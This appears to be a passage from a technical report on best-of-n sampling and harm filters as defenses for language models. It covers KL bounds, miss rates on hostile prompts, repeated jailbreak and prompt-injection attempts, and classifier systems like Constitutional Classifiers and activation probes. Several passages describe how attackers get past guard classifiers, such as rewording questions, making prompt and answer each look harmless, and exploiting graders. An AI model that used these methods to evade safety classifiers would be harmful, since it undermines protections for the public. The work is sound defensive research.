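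With an imperfect filter, shared errors can make resampling look less dangerous on average. Suppose the filter misses every harmful answer on 5% of hostile prompts and none on the other 95%, so its average miss rate is still 5%. At a base harm rate of 0.99, the system releases harm about 5% of the time with either one draw or sixteen. Extra draws add no harm on prompts where the filter catches every harmful answer, and they add almost none where it misses them all, because the first draw is already harmful 99% of the time. This average is less reassuring if attackers can choose their prompts, since anyone who finds one of the bad 5% gets a harmful answer almost every time.

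Real scorers probably fall between these cases, with some errors shared across candidates. Lek and colleagues argue that guard models learn shortcuts, relying on a few telling features of a text instead of its full content. Candidates for the same prompt often have the same features, so a shortcut that fails on one will tend to fail on others. They also found that guard models are overconfident. Qwen3Guard's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for their own guard. A somewhat stricter cutoff will not catch harmful answers that a filter confidently rates as safe.

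*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes how guard models can learn to treat refusal phrases as evidence of safety. Developers often build guard training data with models that already have safety training, and in such data, answers containing refusal phrases are nearly always labeled "unharmful". The researchers tested nine guard models from six families for this shortcut. It matters especially for best-of-n sampling. If a base model tends to apologize before complying with a harmful request, a guard that has learned the shortcut could misjudge most of the candidates in the same way, and drawing more of them would not help.

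### Ranking by a continuous score

A filter divides answers into two groups, but best-of-n usually ranks them by a score that can take many values. Replacing each score with its percentile among the base model's answers to the same prompt makes the effect of n easiest to see. An answer at 0.90 scores better than 90% of what the model would write. If no two answers tie, the percentiles of random answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the scorer measures.

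Best-of-n returns the candidate with the highest percentile. That percentile is below t only if all n candidates are below t, which has probability t^n. The probability density of the winner's percentile is the derivative of t^n, or n × t^(n−1). For a single draw, the density is 1 everywhere. With 16 candidates, it is 16 at the top and about 0.0005 at the middle.

This density also gives the KL divergence between the released answers and the base model's. The divergence is the average, over released answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made them:

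KL = average of log(n × t^(n−1)) = log n + (n − 1) × average of log t

For the highest of n percentiles, the average of log t is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Another common measure is the win rate, the chance that the released answer scores better than one fresh answer from the base model. The fresh answer and the n candidates are n + 1 draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score best. The fresh answer therefore scores best with probability 1/(n + 1), and the win rate is n/(n + 1).

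| Candidates | KL divergence, in nats | Win rate | Chance that the released answer is in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 15% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% | 92% |

Gao and colleagues used the same KL formula in their experiments, which gave about 6 nats for 1,000 candidates and about 10 for 60,000. The last column changes much faster than the divergence. With four candidates the released answer is rarely from the top 1%, and with 256 it nearly always is. At large n, the scorer's accuracy on that top 1% therefore matters more than its average accuracy, which is why the gold score can fall.

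The scorer itself decides which answer wins, so a high win rate does not show that answers are safer. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also gives the win rate for resampling until an answer meets a threshold. If a share s of answers meets it, the win rate is 1 − s/2, the KL divergence is log(1/s), and the average number of draws is 1/s. For the hostile prompt with a base harm rate of 0.99, 5.9% of answers meet the threshold, so the win rate is 97% and the system needs 17 draws on average, but 85% of the answers it accepts are harmful.

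### When the KL formula is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers treat as the exact KL divergence, is an upper bound, and that the true value can be far lower. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores better. As n grows, the system returns the better answer nearly every time. Selection can at most double that answer's probability from one half, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 4.55 nats at 256 candidates.

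The formula is close to exact when every possible answer is so unlikely that the n candidates are almost certainly all different. It becomes loose when the model is likely to draw the winning answer more than once. Beirami and colleagues saw this when they asked Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, for the capital of France. The model has few likely answers to that question, and the formula was already well above the true divergence with about 20 candidates.

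Selection for low harm often favors short stock refusals, so the formula may overstate how much selection changes the output. If the best-scoring answer is a stock refusal that the base model writes 5% of the time, the divergence levels off at log 20, or 3.0 nats, as the system draws more candidates.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the same bound differently and showed that it is exact if the scores form a continuous range without gaps or jumps and each score belongs to only one answer. The proof compares the distributions of scores, then uses the fact that converting scores back to answers cannot increase the divergence. Real scorers give some different answers the same score, so the formula is best read as an upper limit on how much selection can change the output by this measure.

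### No answer becomes more than n times as likely

Best-of-n cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as it is under the base model, even if the scorer is useless or an attacker controls it. The system can release an answer only if it appears among the n candidates. If the base model writes that answer with probability π, the chance that it appears at least once is at most n × π. The same limit applies to any group of answers, including the group of all harmful ones.

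Best-of-n sampling can raise the chance of a harmful answer to at most n times the base rate, which is reassuring for ordinary prompts. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful, best-of-16 releases a harmful answer at most 16 times in 100,000, even with the worst possible scorer. For hostile prompts, this limit can be too high to be informative, since 16 times a base harm rate of 0.2 is more than 1. The worst possible scorer ranks harmful answers above all others, so it releases one whenever one appears among the candidates. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the base harm rate. With four candidates and a base harm rate of 0.2, that is 59%. Random selection would leave the rate at 20%, and a perfect scorer would reduce it to 0.16%.

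In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) use the factor of n to bound the effect of scoring errors. They measure how often a scorer disagrees with the true ranking of two random answers from the base model. If one of those answers is instead the winner of best-of-n, the scorer can disagree at most n times as often. A scorer that misranks 2% of random pairs could therefore misrank up to 32% of pairs that include the winner of best-of-16. At 50 candidates, the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer limits the error rate.

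Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the size of the scorer's errors instead and find that the limit on its average error for released answers grows with the square root of n. If the scorer's typical error on random answers is 0.1, its average error on the answers that best-of-16 releases can be as high as 0.4. Both results describe the worst case. A scorer whose mistakes are spread evenly over all answers will do much better than one whose mistakes are mostly among the top scores.

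### Why hostile prompts do double damage

An attack that gets past the base model's own safety training raises the base harm rate. It can also raise the scorer's miss rate, because the unusual prompts and answers it produces may look unlike anything in the scorer's training data. Suppose an attack raises the base harm rate from 0.2 to 0.99 and the miss rate from 5% to 30%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 10%:

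| Base harm rate | Miss rate | Harmful share of accepted answers | Harm released with one draw | Harm released with up to 16 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.20 | 30% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 85% | 5.0% | 52% |
| 0.99 | 30% | 97% | 30% | 97% |

The change in the miss rate is the main one that affects an operator who refuses after one failure. Both changes affect an operator who resamples, and in the last row the defense then has almost no effect.

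Some evidence suggests that guard models are less accurate on unfamiliar attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones that the researchers wrote using professional-sounding pretexts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. The paper suggests that Qwen3Guard may have been overfitted to public benchmarks. The new set was small, and the guards were classifying prompts. A harm scorer also sees the answer, which may reveal what a clever prompt conceals, so its accuracy might fall less. Still, the guards differed enough that an operator should test a scorer on new attacks before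 trusting its published miss rate.

### Repeated queries

So far, the attacker has sent one query. If the whole defended system releases harm with probability q each time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k independent queries is

1 − (1 − q)^k

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 1% chance of success per attempt, which becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts. They also asked Llama 2-7B, an old and small model, to answer 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak or change of wording. Their AI judge found no harmful answers when each request was answered once, but with 100 answers per request it found at least one for half of the requests. If every request had the same risk, a rate of 0.7% per answer would produce that result.

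Some of those answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so the true figure may be lower. Nguyen and colleagues warn that choosing among many answers can amplify a judge's false positives. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of a hundred such answers. Both the measurement and the defense therefore have more chances for a scoring error as the number of answers grows.

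The formula applies to one prompt at a time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed it with jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts. On each prompt, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts. The average success rate over all prompts rose more slowly, because a few prompts had a very low chance of success on each attempt.

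Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show a similar slowdown. VentureBeat reported that prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, succeeded in coding environments 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attack had started with a 4.7% chance, the formula would give 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. A simple mixture fits better. If half the attacks had a 9.4% chance per attempt and half could never succeed, the figures would be 31% and 50%. The attackers also adapted between attempts, which the formula doesn't include.

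Safeguards can lower the success rate of attacks without stopping it from rising over repeated attempts. According to a later VentureBeat article on Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on a system that operates a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Resampling inside the defense has much the same effect as letting the attacker try again. For the prompt with a base harm rate of 0.99 and a miss rate of 5%, a system that refuses after one failed check releases harm 5% of the time, so an attacker needs about 14 queries for an even chance of success. A system that resamples up to 16 times gives the attacker slightly better than even odds with a single query. Against the system that refuses, the attacker has to send the same suspicious request repeatedly, and the operator can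 notice that and block the account.

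## Threshold filters in working systems

Early systems with a threshold filter drew several candidates and discarded the ones that failed. The filters large AI companies describe today usually check a single answer as the model writes it, and stop or replace it if it fails. Cost and speed probably explain much of this change, because resampling worked well in some early tests.

### Filtering for toxicity

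In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind tested a filter on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The system drew up to four continuations of a prompt and released the first one that a classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity, defined as language rude enough to make people leave a discussion. If all four failed, it released the one with the lowest score, so it never refused, and on difficult prompts it amounted to best-of-4 sampling ranked by toxicity.

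The researchers then generated 25 continuations per prompt and counted how often at least one was toxic according to Perspective API, a commercial classifier that the filter did not use. They compared the filter with removing toxic documents from the training data. The strictest version of this approach removed 78% of the documents.

| Prompt | No protection | Filter on answers | Strictest filter on training data | Both |
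|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 87% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| Not toxic | 44% | 5% | 17% | 1% |
| None | 16% | 1% | 4% | 1% |

Drawing four samples and scoring them with a small classifier did better than discarding most of the training data. Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity and saw little difference in how grammatical or comprehensible the text was.

After the researchers applied strong measures against toxicity, the raters found that most of the continuations Perspective API still scored as very toxic were false alarms. Many of these mentioned a minority group. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the flagged texts from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data.

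A scorer with this bias could make a model avoid whole subjects. Welbl and colleagues tested for this by measuring loss, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. Filtering the training data raised the loss most for text about women and ethnic minorities and for tweets in African-American English. Filtering the answers raised it by a similar amount for every group, between 0.09 and 0.13 per token. However, the researchers proved that loss is a poor test of this kind of filter, so the similar increases don't show that it affects all groups equally.

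Suppose a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε. Each text is then at least ε times as likely after filtering as before. Loss is the negative logarithm of a text's probability, so the loss on a text of L tokens rises by at most −log ε in total, or −log(ε)/L per token. A filter that rejected 99% of texts about actresses would therefore add at most 0.046 per token to the loss on a 100-token text. The measured increases were larger than that, so they do not rule out a severe bias.

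*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that detoxification methods steer models away from African-American English and mentions of minorities because the toxicity datasets they rely on tend to associate both with the toxic label. The paper argues that people who use such systems may have to change how they write or hide who they are. Ranking candidates by a harm score with the same bias would probably have the same effect, because candidates that avoid mentioning minorities would tend to rank as less harmful.

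### Filter-then-rank in LaMDA

Google's dialogue model LaMDA (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) used filter-then-rank. The same model wrote and scored the candidates. After each candidate, the software added the name of an attribute, such as "unsafe", and read the probability the model assigned to each possible rating. Because the model had already processed the conversation and the candidate, each score took only a few extra tokens.

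The system dropped every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the others by this sum and released the top one:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The last two terms lower the ranking of evasive answers. GenericBot, a program that replies "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement, scores 70% for sensibleness, higher than some large dialogue models. Its replies would also pass almost any safety filter, but a ranking that rewards specific answers places them near the bottom.

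To train the safety scorer, crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, trying in some of them to provoke unsafe answers. Other crowdworkers labeled the results. On 1,458 provocative turns held out of training, raters judged 88% of answers from the original 137-billion-parameter model to be safe. The safety and quality work raised this to 94.6%, and the finished system reached 95.2%. Model size made much less difference than this work did. The 2-billion-parameter version of LaMDA scored 93.8%, well above the original model, which was almost 70 times larger.

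The share of sensible answers also rose from 80% to 93% with the safety and quality work, so the filter did not make the system noticeably dull. However, these figures do not show how much the filter contributed, because Thoppilan and colleagues also used their scorers to pick 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million and trained the model to write more like them. That training lowers the harm rate before filtering, and the published scores combine both effects.

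### A strict cutoff for injuries in stories

The best early evidence on resampling comes from *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), which used an artificial task. A model added one sentence to a short piece of fan fiction, and any new injury to a character counted as a catastrophe. A classifier with 304 million parameters scored each sentence, and the system resampled until one passed.

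The researchers wanted the strictest cutoff that left the stories about as good as before. They asked people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, where a 50% preference for the filtered sentences would mean no loss of quality. They then chose the lowest cutoff at which they could be confident that this preference stayed above 48%. That cutoff was about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter rejected even sentences with very low harm scores.

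In a test on 100,033 new examples, four versions of the classifier each missed two or three of the 2,447 that contained an injury, a miss rate of about 0.1%. They also wrongly rejected between 24.5% and 27.8% of the harmless examples. Yet people preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time, so they hardly noticed that harmless text was being discarded.

In use, the filter rejected 50% to 60% of sentences, so the system resampled, needing 2 to 2.5 draws on average for each sentence it released. If it had refused after the first rejection, it would have failed on at least a quarter of harmless sentences. With resampling, the final classifier would accept about 74,000 of the test examples, only two of them injurious.

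Stories suit a strict filter because almost any scene can continue without an injury. A filter this strict may reject every useful answer to a question about poisons, no matter how many candidates the system samples. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their system's reliability to the strict cutoff and say that others still need to test this approach on open-ended tasks.

The low miss rate also applies only to ordinary stories. Contractors paid to write injuries that the first classifier would miss needed 13 minutes per success with a special editing tool. Adding successful attacks to the training data doubled this to 26 minutes. All four versions of the classifier had looked equally good on ordinary stories, so an operator who had measured only the miss rate on those stories could not have told the weaker classifier from the stronger one.

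### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field. The work focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model uses it to generate training examples, so the developers can change what the filters block by editing the list and retraining.

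The system has two classifiers. One reads the prompt and can block it before the base model answers. The other reads the answer as the base model writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a cutoff, the system stops the answer.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and the estimates after four successive tokens would be 0.02, 0.05, 0.61 and 0.30. The system stops at the third token, so the lower fourth estimate comes too late to matter. Sharma and colleagues wanted training to reflect this. They gradually replaced each token's estimate with the highest one so far:

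estimate at token t = the maximum of σ(z₁), σ(z₂), …, σ(z_t)

Here z is the classifier's raw score at a token. A false alarm on one token of a harmless answer then counts in training as a false alarm on the whole answer, since in use it would cut off the whole answer.

The researchers first asked people to try to break a prototype. They estimate that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, with rewards of up to $15,000 for a method that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports described a method that got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. Many of the best reports exploited the automatic grader, which gave credit for long or loosely related answers.

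One report seemed to succeed at first because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the output. The classifier had worked correctly, so measuring its miss rate would not have revealed the error.

On a sample of prompts from this exercise, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product.

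A later version, limited to chemical weapons, was far more practical. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In automated tests with new kinds of attack, it cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. The 86% and the earlier 14% come from different sets of prompts, so the two versions' results are not directly comparable. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the earlier figure was low because participants had reworded the questions to get around the classifiers, and some of the reworded questions were no longer requests for anything very harmful.

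Refusals rose slightly on average but more on questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student would get more of them than the average user.

### A cheaper successor

Attackers later found ways to make a prompt and its answer each look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together as the model writes. Used alone, it was more robust than the older pair of classifiers but used 50% more compute, so the researchers looked for ways to run it less often.

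The next version added a smaller classifier that screened all traffic and passed only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to the larger one. A false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first classifier can use little compute and err on the side of flagging.

The final version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. The probe multiplies the language model's activations (the internal numbers the model computes as it writes) by learned weights and adds up the results to get a harm score. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

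A single odd token can raise the probe's score enough to block an answer, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training. They also gave most weight to the places where its harm scores were highest. A harmful answer often begins harmlessly, and this weighting let the probe score the beginning as harmless without a penalty.

If the probe's score passes a cutoff, a larger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

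final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier together caught more attacks than either did alone. A second scorer helps most when it does not share the first one's errors, and these two tended to make different mistakes, whereas two separate classifiers agreed with each other more closely.

The table compares the four systems. An attack is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

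| System | Compute, relative to the older system | Serious attacks found | Attack queries sent | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the older system added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds less than 1%. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged about one in 110 of those for refusal.

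The evidence that the final version is also more robust is weaker, because the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced three or four serious attacks on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through. Still, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the reward program did find some for the version with two classifiers, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

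### What providers say they deploy

Google also uses probes in its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that informed them, on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble requests from people who defend computer systems. In the paper's best design, the probe classifies a request alone when its score is very high or very low, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifies the rest.

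Consulting Flash on about 8% of prompts gave fewer errors than either one alone, though the margin of error was wide. The paper separately reports a combination that beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The experiments covered only prompts, so they provide no evidence about filtering answers. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

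OpenAI has published less detail. Its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) reports that the company's classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar two-stage OpenAI filter for biology. A fast classifier detects whether the conversation concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute runs only if it does.

By 2026, filters could distinguish one product from another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the general-use version, has extra protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A LessWrong review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, describes the difference as classifiers placed on top of the model.

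Fable's filters also changed what happens after an alarm, falling back to another model's answer instead of a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), classifiers check for both risky requests and harmful answers. When one raises an alarm, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a capable model with less ability in biology. More than 95% of sessions had no fallback, according to early Anthropic figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

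All these systems block, stop or redirect a request. There is no public evidence that any large provider draws several candidates and ranks them by harm before releasing one. Cunningham and colleagues list using classifier scores in the sampling process as future work, which suggests their system did not do so in January 2026. Providers could be using selection without announcing it, since they keep some details of their defenses secret. Sharma and colleagues, for example, left out parts of their method for security reasons.

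### Why providers check one answer

Chat services usually stream an answer, showing it as the model writes it. A 500-token answer takes ten seconds to write at 50 tokens per second, but streaming lets the user start reading almost at once. Best-of-n has to finish and score every candidate before it can show the first word, so the user would wait at least ten seconds even if the system wrote all the candidates at the same time. Sharma and colleagues treat streaming and a short wait for the first token as requirements for any practical safeguard.

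When a system streams its answer, the user may read the beginning of a harmful response before the classifier stops it. A filter that waits for the complete answer avoids this. Streaming also makes resampling awkward, because the system would have to erase a half-finished answer and start another while the user watches.

The extra compute is a good argument against drawing several candidates for every prompt. Generating four candidates takes about four times as much compute as generating one, whereas the newest classifiers add very little. The argument is much weaker if the system draws again only when the filter flags an answer. At the 0.05% flag rate in Anthropic's trial, three extra draws per flagged answer would add only about 0.15% to the number of answers the model generates.

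Providers also want refusals they can predict and explain. With a fixed cutoff, an operator can choose roughly how often the system refuses. Sharma and colleagues searched for the pair of cutoffs that caught the most attacks while staying within set limits on false alarms, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on one collection of conversations. Users can also see a block. Interconnects notes that Fable's main filters notify users of a block, and users who disagree with it can complain.

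Ranking by harm can fail without anyone noticing. If the selector picks a vague candidate over a good one, the user sees only a disappointing answer, and the operator has no refusal to count or investigate.

### When drawing again helps

Resampling is most useful when a false alarm depends on how one particular answer is written. In the cleaning-products example, a filter might reject an answer for unnecessary detail about the fumes, and the next draft might leave that detail out and pass. False alarms in the injury experiment were of this kind, since the next sentence was often about something else. In such cases, a system that refuses after the first alarm needlessly gives up a good answer.

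Sampling more answers helps little when a filter rejects the subject itself. If an input classifier blocks the prompt, every new answer would still be a reply to the same prompt. Fable 5 had this problem at launch, when Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

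Sending the request to a weaker model is a compromise between refusing and resampling. An ordinary user still gets an answer, which Anthropic considers a far better experience than a refusal. When the prompt is hostile, resampling from the same model can release more harm than refusing would. A weaker model reduces that danger because it lacks some of the stronger model's dangerous knowledge. The method requires a second model that is good enough for ordinary users but not capable enough to help an attacker much, and a provider may not have one for every kind of harm.

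## How selection comes to exploit the scorer as n grows

Ranking many candidates makes errors at the top of the scorer's range especially important. Most research on this problem uses scorers of general answer quality, where a higher score means a better answer. Here, a higher score from a harm scorer means a safer answer.

### The winner's curse

The winner's curse occurs even if the scorer overrates and underrates answers equally often.

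Suppose the base model's answers have an average quality of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds random error with the same spread. On average, best-of-n then gives these results:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Half of the winner's score is error, however many candidates there are. Gao and colleagues give the general formula:

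expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of true quality and E is the variance of the errors. In the example they are equal, so the fraction is one half. If the errors had three times the standard deviation of true quality, E would be nine times V, and only a tenth of the winner's lead would reflect true quality.

The formula is exact when quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Under those conditions, noise reduces the benefit of selection, but the best-scoring candidate is still the best choice and adding candidates still helps. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true quality of the selected answers eventually fell, so this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation.

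### Rare, large errors

Now suppose the scorer is exact except on one answer in 1,000, chosen at random, to which it gives ten extra points. The chance that the set includes one of these overrated answers is 10% with 100 candidates and 63% with 1,000. If it does, an overrated answer almost certainly wins, although its true quality is only average. The average quality of the released answer therefore falls from about 2.3 with 100 candidates to about 1.4 with 1,000, whereas a perfect scorer would have raised it from 2.5 to 3.2.

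*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes how much damage large errors can do. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The paper considers a system that accepts only answers scoring above a cutoff, as that cutoff rises without limit. Best-of-n behaves similarly, since a larger n raises the score an answer needs to win.

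As the score cutoff rises, the average quality of the accepted answers falls back to the base model's average if the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality. This happens because a huge score then almost always comes from a huge error, so it isn't evidence of quality. If the errors have a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the cutoff.

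Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One of these, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which has a light tail. The researchers also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring string they found scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary text, but the Llama model had a probability of about e^−1340 of writing it, so best-of-n would almost certainly never sample it.

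Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, which should not cause a decline if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues therefore think the decline occurs because errors and quality are related. In one of their examples, the scorer is exact on very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors on middling ones. Very good answers are so rare that nearly all the highest scores go to overrated middling answers.

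Gao and colleagues give a similar explanation. If longer answers were always better in the scorer's training data, the scorer may have learned to score longer answers higher without limit. Selection then finds answers longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer makes an answer better. This error is systematic rather than random, so it affects many candidates in the same way.

### How the gold score rises and falls

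In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had 3 million to 3 billion. A base model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers. The researchers chose a formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. It fitted well:

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the gain in average gold score over the base model, in standard deviations, and d measures the strength of selection. The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it.

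Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero when d is 2. The KL divergence is then 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives about 147 candidates.

| Candidates | KL divergence, in nats | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
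| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first 16 candidates bring 90% of the possible gain in gold score. After the peak, the gold score falls slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million candidates.

The location of the peak is very sensitive to β. The best number of candidates would be about six if β were 0.5 and 24 million if it were 0.125. An operator therefore cannot take a safe n from someone else's experiment, even if the two scorers seem about equally good.

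The curve is also an average over many prompts, and results for single prompts can be far more erratic. Gao and colleagues show the answers that a 12-million-parameter scorer selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, it picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a confused description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55.

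### Better scorers and better base models

Larger scorers were harder to exploit. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly and the peak gold score rose. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two scorers with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, regardless of their size or how much training data they had. They found only weak evidence for this. If they are right, an operator could get a rough idea of a scorer's robustness from an ordinary accuracy test before running any selection.

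In a comparison of base models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger model started with better answers and gained less from selection. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. In this test, a more capable base model did not make the scorer easier to exploit, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

All these results come from an artificial setting. The gold and proxy scorers had the same architecture, and the gold scorer's scores may not match what people want. Exploiting that mismatch would not lower the gold score, so the experiment could not detect it.

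### Best-of-n compared with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also trained the base model by reinforcement learning against the same scorers. The gold score again rose and then fell, but followed a different formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce either the gain or the decline. Best-of-n always draws from the base model, so a million candidates would produce a divergence of only 12.8 nats. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, so the changes add up much faster.

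Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike at equal proxy scores. Early in training, reinforcement learning had a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score, but its gold score later peaked higher. So a fixed limit on KL divergence would not be equally strict for the two methods, and neither was clearly better at avoiding overoptimization.

### Can harm fall and then rise again?

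Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove that the curve can turn only once. Their theorem concerns selection methods with a single setting, such as n, and has three conditions:

- Raising the setting shifts probability steadily toward answers with higher proxy scores.
- The rate at which an answer's log-probability changes with the setting increases with its proxy score.
- The true reward is never negative and has an upper limit.

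Best-of-n meets the first two conditions. Going from 4 to 16 candidates, for example, multiplies the density at percentile t by 4t^12, which increases with t. The theorem concludes that the average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. Which of these happens depends on how true reward changes at the two ends of the proxy ranking:

| Lowest proxy scores | Highest proxy scores | Average true reward as n grows |
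|---|---|---|
| Rises with score | Rises with score | Improves throughout |
| Rises with score | Falls with score | Improves, then declines |
| Falls with score | Rises with score | Declines, then improves |
| Falls with score | Falls with score | Declines throughout |
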